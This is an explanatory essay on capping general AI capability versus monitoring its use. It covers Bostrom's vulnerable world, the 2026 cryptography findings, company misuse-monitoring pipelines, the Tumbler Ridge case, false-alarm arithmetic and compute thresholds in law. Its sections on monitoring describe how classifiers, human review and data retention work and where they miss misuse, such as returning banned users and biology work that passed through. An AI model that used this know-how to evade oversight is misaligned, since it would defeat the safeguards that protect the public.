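# Capping General AI Capability as an Alternative to Monitoring Its Use

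## Why banning dangerous knowledge leads to a choice between limiting AI and watching its users

A general AI system is a program that can work on problems in many fields without having been built for any one of them. The strongest of these systems now do original research, and some research produces knowledge that can hurt people on a large scale, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily or how to break the encryption that protects bank transfers. States can already respond to such knowledge with a narrow ban, which forbids one body of dangerous knowledge or one technology and leaves everything around it alone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) cites a strict American case. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all information on how to design or make nuclear weapons is classified until the government declassifies it, whatever its source, even if a physicist worked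 it out alone.

General AI makes bans like that one harder to maintain, and people who want to keep them can turn to two broader kinds of control. Use monitoring means recording or inspecting what people ask AI systems to do, to find dangerous use. AI companies already do a good deal of it. A capability ceiling, or cap, forbids anyone to build or release a general AI system above a set level. A ceiling prevents the good uses of the stronger system as well as the bad ones, but if no available system can do the dangerous work, nobody needs to read people's requests to look for it.

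### The argument step by step

The reasoning that leads from a narrow ban to these two controls has four steps.

1. A society bans a body of dangerous knowledge. It forbids people to publish it, teach it or do research on it.
2. A general AI research system can work the same knowledge out again from material that the ban leaves open, such as textbooks, published papers and ordinary reasoning.
3. Anyone who can put questions freely to such a system can therefore get the knowledge, whether or not a forbidden text survives anywhere.
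4. To keep the ban effective, the society must either control what people get from the system, request by request, or keep the system below the level at which it could do the work at all.

Step 2 is an empirical assumption, and the rest of the argument depends on it. It is most plausible in mathematics, where a researcher needs little beyond thought and computing time, and less plausible in other fields. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that new scientific knowledge will often require experiments on people or organizations, such as drug tests, and that the burden experiments place on society strictly limits how fast anyone can learn. If they are right, a system might propose a hundred changes to a virus with no way to tell which of them works. Physical materials are another limit, since someone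 with a complete nuclear bomb design still needs plutonium. In fields like these, a society can guard the laboratories and materials, so it has much less need to reach step 4.

The assumption can also hold to different degrees. A system that needs weeks of specialist guidance and a large company's computing budget to rederive a dangerous result poses a different problem from one that can do it for a teenager in an afternoon.

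### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case bears on step 2. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading American AI developers, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages private and proves who sent them, and most of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

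The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027 instead of taking several years as planned.

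Three days earlier, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) had issued their own statement, which connected the findings to a more general ability. They wrote that the newest models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and that this skill has "real implications" for the systems that secure communications. This is a case of entanglement, in which a beneficial and a dangerous ability depend on the same underlying skill, so that removing one weakens the other. For example, some widely used ciphers are safe only while it stays hard to split a very large number into its prime factors, so a system that gets better at factoring gets better at both number theory and codebreaking.

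The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA sounded more alarmed in a separate notice to the operators of classified and military systems, where it said that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, pose "a significant threat" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The two judgments are compatible, since the NSA was warning about adversaries who already store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it once they have the means.

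The episode is good but incomplete evidence for step 2. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, as one would expect if any sufficiently capable system could find them. Because the flaws are mathematical, finding them may not have required stolen documents or secret materials. But expert researchers ran the models, and the companies have not disclosed their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the models did. Nor had anyone banned this knowledge, since attacking ciphers is a normal and legal part of cryptography. The case supports the view that experts can reach dangerous results with frontier models, but it does not settle whether an ordinary customer could.

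Two cases from the same year suggest that the companies decide whether to publish an attack by whether it threatens systems in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, and the company was open about both. In December, when deployed cryptography was at stake, it did not describe the work openly.

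It is unclear how long the secret will last. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a privacy and security researcher's account from December 4, describes a public working from small clues while the people who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack a widely used family of elliptic curves with an ordinary computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, passed on a similar report from a source he trusts. Nobody in a position to know has confirmed either account. A correct guess would reveal only the target, but that would give a capable researcher or AI system a head start on finding the method.

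### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom had imagined much the same leak seven years earlier, in a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement are enough.

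Szilard would want to keep this quiet. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to explain why, and every explanation would spread the secret. Suppose he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories. Universities would have to close their physics departments. The dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, some would work it out, and some of those would tell friends to show off what they knew. Spies and careless employees would leak it too. In the unlikely event that nothing leaked, scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. The government could try to ban the ingredients, but no civilization can do without metal, and old glass would remain scattered around for a long time. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people have no glass or electricity, live under constant surveillance, and face execution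 on the spot for owning banned materials.

He draws a general hypothesis from this story. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present state of affairs, which has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes by individuals or small groups virtually impossible. Second, no reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would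 destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

He considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing what people want, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance.

He thinks restricting technology fails as a general solution. Stopping it altogether would require an end to inventive activity nearly everywhere, which is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it succeeded. He does favor forgoing particular lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and he would like protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they guard against. These measures delay the danger, but where defense remains much harder than attack, the vulnerability outlasts the delay.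 Censorship is also "at best a stopgap measure", because someone else can independently rediscover the suppressed information. This is step 2 of the argument above, with human scientists in place of the AI system.

Changing people's motives helps little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person, a thousand or a million to succeed. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the group moves it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). That is a tenth of the range if the possibilities span three orders of magnitude, or a twentieth if they span six.

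That leaves policing and global governance, and he treats policing as the main defense against a lone attacker. As an example of intensive policing, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone must wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones upload everything continuously, and AI software classifies the wearer's movements and the objects nearby. When something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world output. The $140 is a supposition about future prices, not an estimate of what such a system would have cost in 2019.

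Bostrom acknowledges the danger and chose the Orwellian name deliberately. Such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. Building it in advance and leaving it switched off would still create "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later switch it on. But waiting for proof of danger might leave only hours or days to build a system that takes years. He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, but declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

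Bostrom's argument does not transfer to AI unchanged, because monitoring AI use can be far less intrusive than a tag around the neck. If the dangerous knowledge comes from an AI system running on a company's computers, it may be enough to inspect the requests sent to those computers. Once people can run an equally capable system at home, inspecting those requests is no longer enough, and surveillance would have to move toward the kind Bostrom imagined, in which the authorities see whatever anyone types.

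A ceiling on AI capability is a form of Bostrom's first response, the one he trusts least. It is narrower than a halt to all technology, and the hardware it targets is easier to find than glass and batteries, because training a frontier model takes a very large amount of specialized equipment. But it restricts a general research tool, whereas Bostrom would give up only particular dangerous lines of work. His point about scientists abroad also applies, because a country that is alone in keeping to a ceiling gains only the time that developers elsewhere need to pass it. A lasting ceiling therefore depends on his fourth response, some means of getting states to keep an agreement.

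### The third response: letting the knowledge spread

The four steps lead to a choice between monitoring and a ceiling only if a society insists on keeping the ban. It could instead accept that the knowledge will get out and work to make it less harmful. This approach is usually called resilience, and its best-known defenders in the AI debate are Narayanan and Kapoor. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose effects arrive over decades as organizations learn to use it, which leaves time to adapt. They make resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risk and warn that drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

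A follow-up from May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, answers a critic who accepts much of its economic picture but thinks that cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies can release. Stephen Downes, a commentator who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections to extraordinary measures: such measures restrict activity on the basis of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of governance. The first two apply almost by definition to a capability ceiling, since it binds every developer because of what a few users might do. They also apply to blanket monitoring, which is why resilience is an alternative to both.

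Resilience worked in the cryptography case, partly by luck. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat, the quantum computer, and the standards they produced happen to rest on mathematics that does not share the newly found weaknesses, so defenders could switch to them. Bostrom worries about cases where defenders have no such alternative. He notes that there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons.

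Even here the protection is partial. New encryption does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and may knock out important systems. The replacement standards are also open to the same kind of search. On November 30 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind these standards, which outside cryptographers judged interesting but no threat to anything in use. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning also faces a difficulty here. They are reassured about AI because institutions adopt new technology slowly, but this also delays defenses, and an attacker with one good mathematical result can act without waiting for institutions to change.

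In practice, responses can be combined. Anthropic and OpenAI used both secrecy and faster migration, and they are adding request-level safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not offer to stop building stronger models. They pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones building them, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument has less force against a cap that binds all developers than against one that binds only some.

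### Where a ceiling can sit

A ceiling on AI capability can limit how much training a model gets, what that training contains, or the release of the finished model.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development and deployment. The part of development that uses the most computing power is training, in which computers process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. For example, the model predicts the next word on millions of web pages, and its parameters are corrected after each wrong prediction. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests, such as a request to translate a letter into French.

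Engineers measure both in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, such as 2.5 times 1.2. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, is the number of operations per second. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or 86,400 seconds, performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

A cap on training compute forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to track. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of power, and that a handful of companies dominate key steps in making those chips. An inspector can find such a data center, measure its capacity and cut off its supply. Monitoring would then focus on the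 few owners of large computing clusters, and ordinary users could in principle be left alone. Sastry and colleagues nonetheless list threats to personal privacy among the risks of governing compute, which is one reason they recommend exempting small-scale computing. They also note that a cap can miss dangerous models, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and some small, specialized models may be dangerous even though they took little compute to train.

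A ceiling on content restricts what a model is trained on without limiting how much. A developer might remove papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data and otherwise build as large a model as it likes. Of the three ceilings, this is the closest to the original narrow ban, and it has the same weakness: a model that reasons well enough may reconstruct the missing material from ordinary biology. Experiments are needed to determine how far present models can do this.

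A ceiling on release lets a developer build the model but restricts who may use it. The developer might keep it in-house or offer it only to vetted laboratories. The December findings show how such a delay helps, since the companies found the weaknesses before customers had the models, which gave defenders time to act. This limit does not prevent misuse by the developer's own staff or by a thief who copies the model, and both companies said they had tightened security around their most capable systems.

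Monitoring also depends on the developer keeping the model's parameters private. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. A hospital could download such a model and use it on patient records without sending them outside the building. No company would see what its doctors asked, or what anyone else running their own copy asked. The developer could not take the model back, because other people would already have copies.

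## How AI companies monitor what people do with their models

The main advantage of monitoring over capping capability is that people who mean no harm can still use the capability. A chemist can keep using the strongest model on the market while the company that runs it looks for the few customers who want to hurt someone. But to find them, the company has to check everyone, at least with software. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a good deal about how they do this, and their systems are similar.

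### From an automatic flag to a call to the police

AI companies use software for the first round of monitoring. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists tools that include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible threat") and hash-matching (comparing a short code computed from an uploaded file with the codes of known illegal images). Some classifiers block an answer immediately, while others only raise a flag.

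Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it on for closer study. OpenAI uses people for this step because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it, for example when a thriller writer types the same sentence as someone planning an attack.

If the reviewers find a violation, the company can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. OpenAI also tries to close a banned user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, a little over a tenth of those appealed. Anthropic had reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. These totals cover every kind of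 violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they do not measure how many users are dangerous.

A small number of cases go to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it judges that conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Providers have less discretion over images of child sexual abuse, which US law requires them to report. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026, most of them from hash-matching.

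Governments can also ask OpenAI for user data. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy*, the company provides the data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

A reviewer or a court can see only what the company has stored. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that the company keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. Anthropic follows the same 30-day rule for consumers, but according to its *How long do you store my data?*, if its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Because an automated flag is enough, a chat flagged by mistake can also be kept for years.

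Anthropic and OpenAI both check some users' identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes how users may be asked for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal, but does not use them to train models. OpenAI also occasionally asks for ID. Identity checks help a company enforce a ban against a person instead of an email address. They also make it easier to connect a legal name to what that person has typed.

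### Customers whose data the company does not keep

Many business customers are exempt from much of this under an arrangement called zero data retention, in which the provider agrees not to store their requests or the model's answers. Software can still check each request as it passes through, but can't compare it with earlier ones. Both companies now think checking requests one at a time is not enough for their strongest models, because some misuse, such as a long espionage campaign, shows up only as a pattern across many requests.

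Anthropic acted first. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since June 9, 2026, the company has kept requests and answers for 30 days on its most capable class of models, which includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with added safeguards. The rule applied even to customers with zero-retention contracts. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, software flags it. A log they cannot alter records each access.

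Anthropic lost business because of the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many firms declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

OpenAI took the opposite position on August 19, when it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep the exemption and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Software examines related requests together, either on infrastructure the customer controls or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the activity but not the text. However, OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images for staff to review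 and report.

Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends warnings to the customer's staff. The company planned a phased rollout for the fall of 2026. In the meantime, its *API and data retention* still requires 30-day storage for its strongest models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, unless the company expressly authorizes an exception. Eligible customers can already use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications.

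A warning's usefulness depends on who receives it. A bank that learns of a strange pattern in its own traffic can catch a rogue employee or a thief using stolen credentials, but the warning is of little use if the people who run the organization are the danger. OpenAI's design at least gives the provider a label, and the provider can cut the customer off.

The DeepLearning.AI analysis raises a more basic objection to both designs, which is that the company's software has to unlock and read the data to find patterns in it. A promise that employees cannot see a conversation is therefore weaker than a promise that the company's systems cannot see it. Neither company had published an independent audit at the time of the August announcements.

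### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The German broadcaster DW reported that she then went to a local secondary school, killed five children and a teacher, and took her own life. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that 27 people were injured.

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged a woman's ChatGPT account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on February 26, 2026 (O'Leary, 2026).

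The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Standard, that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to act on the posts. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes lawsuits filed by people from Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, whose work includes public relations, overruled them. OpenAI says the case fell short of the threshold.

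OpenAI's system for spotting returning users also failed to catch another ChatGPT account that Van Rootselaar had opened. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI on February 24. In the letter two days later, O'Leary committed the company to several changes, including a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Most importantly, OpenAI's referral criteria now allow for the possibility that a user is about to commit violence without having discussed the target, the means or the timing. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would report it under these criteria. She also wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months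 ago", so the company may have started loosening them before the attack. The letter does not mention any review of accounts OpenAI had closed under the older standard.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

On June 10, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, which covers social media and AI chatbots. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). On September 29, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new bill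 (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general accused the company of withholding the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). In a separate investigation, the provincial privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents. By October 30, the company had asked a court to review that order, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

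In June 2025 the filter worked and people read what it found, so a more sensitive filter would not have changed the outcome. The people reading had to decide how sure they needed to be before sending police to someone's door, and a company that monitors hundreds of millions of people faces that decision constantly.

### Why most alarms are false

Take a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as OpenAI has, and suppose that 100 of them are dangerous. A filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. That would be an excellent filter. It flags 99 of the 100 dangerous people, and it also flags 0.1 percent of the other 1,199,999,900, which is about 1.2 million. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is therefore

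99 / (99 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.00008,

or about one in 12,000. The filter is rarely wrong about any one person, but harmless people outnumber dangerous ones by 12 million to one, so even a tiny error rate buries the true alarms.

A second stage of review helps a great deal. Suppose human reviewers send investigators 95 percent of the dangerous users they review and 1 percent of the harmless ones, and the investigators then judge those cases equally well.

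| Stage | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| After the filter | 99 | 1.2 million | 1 in 12,000 |
| After human review | 94 | 12,000 | 1 in 130 |
| After investigation | 89 | 120 | 2 in 5 |

After the final stage, the police would receive about 209 names a week, more than half of them names of harmless people. Eleven dangerous people would have been missed. These figures are optimistic because they depend on each stage making its mistakes independently. A reviewer reading the same ambiguous conversation may well make the same mistake as the filter.

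This would require reviewers to read the private conversations of 1.2 million people every week. At ten minutes per person, that is 200,000 hours of work a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers. If different people were flagged each week, reviewers would read the conversations of about 62 million people in a year, or one user in 19. More likely, the same groups, such as crime novelists and security researchers, would repeatedly be flagged far more often than other users.

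A company can reduce how much people read by automating the second stage too. If a stronger model did the reviewers' job equally well, people would read only 12,000 conversations a week. The company would also dismiss about five dangerous users a week without a human looking at them.

A company has reason to set a high bar for calling the police. If OpenAI reported everyone left after human review in this example, officers would visit about 130 homes to find one dangerous person. OpenAI made a similar argument after the shooting. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page from Edelson, a law firm that has sued the company, relays OpenAI's statement that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Eight deaths weigh heavily against that distress, but a lower bar would mean many more such visits. There are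 also steps between a ban and a police visit. In rare cases, OpenAI's reviewers can notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress if the family has linked its accounts, and in April the company announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact.

Monitoring works much better for common offenses. If one user in a thousand were a fraudster, the same filter would catch about 1.19 million of them and wrongly flag about 1.2 million other people, so roughly half the alarms would be correct. Monitoring works worst against the rare person who wants to cause a catastrophe, even though preventing catastrophes is what would justify the most intrusive monitoring.

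### What monitoring has caught

The companies' threat reports show that monitoring finds serious misuse. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In November 2025 the company described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which Claude carried out attacks largely on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's investigators had seen this method used by every class of attacker they studied.

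That report covers December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic also describes six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons work. In one, a cell in northern Yemen developed guidance software for rockets and test-fired one. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

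The largest numbers concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba alone.

The five cases involving biology are the closest to the problem of dangerous knowledge. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. The researchers had ties to a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the platform the researchers used was back within days. In two other cases researchers redesigned toxins with Claude's help. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and the same work could lead to new painkillers. Anthropic concludes that no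 classifier can both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields, and that it should offer the strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

Monitoring can also limit what a model will do for legitimate users. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biology questions with both good and bad uses, including questions from honest virologists.

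These reports include only the misuse that companies detected, so nobody can use them to calculate how much was missed. Anthropic also selected its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a typical sample. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which could mean that the safeguards work or that the misuse went undetected. The second Tumbler Ridge account is a rare example of a known miss, and OpenAI learned of it only because of the killings. A company could better estimate its detection rate by having testers imitate dangerous users and counting how many its system flags, though real attackers may behave differently.

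Nor does a detection prove that the company prevented harm. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

### Objections from civil liberties

People who think someone may read their conversations may stop asking about things they would have trouble explaining. A teenager frightened by his own violent thoughts has reason to keep quiet, even though a chatbot might have steered him toward help. OpenAI says it allows factual, historical and educational questions about violence and that reviewers have only limited access to what people write. The size of the effect is uncertain. When users learned in 2025 that OpenAI was keeping chats they had deleted, one angry post drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat. That is evidence of alarm, but it does not show that people changed what they asked.

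In The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve user conversations that it would normally have erased. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ordinary ChatGPT users but not enterprise customers or those with zero data retention. The order therefore fell on the users with the least power to negotiate. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, though OpenAI still held some data from April to September of that year when it last updated the page in October. Deleting conversations quickly is the surest way to keep them out of court, but it also removes the record a company needs to spot slow patterns of misuse.

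A third objection is that data collected for one purpose gets used for others. Anthropic's September report gives this objection some support. The company monitors biology research to prevent weapons, but it also writes that researchers reveal secrets with "valuable defensive information" and that such insights could inform governments. It does not assert that the scientists in its case studies intended harm. When Anthropic uses monitoring to stop distillation, it also protects its own business as well as the public. The companies answer with limits on storage, access and use. Anthropic, for example, promises to use identity documents only to confirm identity and to meet its safety and legal obligations. But these limits are mostly company policy, which a company can change when it judges that the risk has grown, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

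Companies can also study conversations without looking at individuals. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this, and tells users that it analyzes usage patterns while protecting their data. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small, and shows analysts a description of each remaining group, such as "people asking for help with tax forms". Software still processes the conversations, but the analysts do not have to read them. This can reveal a new kind of fraud shared by thousands of accounts, and the company can then build a classifier for it. It is poorly suited to finding one person planning an attack, because dropping small groups to protect privacy would drop that person too.

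## Compute thresholds in law and how fast they lose their meaning

A company that monitors use has to look at its customers, but a law can apply to the model itself. Legislators then need a way to identify which models are powerful enough to matter, preferably before anyone has used them. In the European Union and the United States, they chose training compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It would be a ceiling if the law forbade training above it, but none of the laws described here does. These laws are still useful evidence about ceilings, because a compute ceiling would need the same measurements and would go out of date for the same reasons.

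### How to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two methods. For many language models a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model sees in training. The 6 reflects how training works. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

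6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

In the second method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one example, the European Commission (2025) assumes an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that. At this rate, 16,000 H100s would finish the run above in about 53 days. An inspector who knows the size of a data center and the length of a run can therefore check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

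For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion in the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the EU's main threshold.

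The Commission's general rule is that developers count all computing that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private practice examples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Safety tests do not count, and neither do research experiments that only teach the staff better methods. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25.

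### What happens when a model crosses the line

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model will usually count as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

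The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is meant to catch dangerous ability. The Act presumes that a model above it can match or exceed the most advanced models and may pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives easier development of chemical or biological weapons as one example of such risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Publishing the model's parameters does not exempt the provider from these duties. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable as those above it.

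These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), still shows enforcement for general-purpose models starting in August 2026.

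The United States set the first compute threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put it at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above that threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, safety test results and security measures. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

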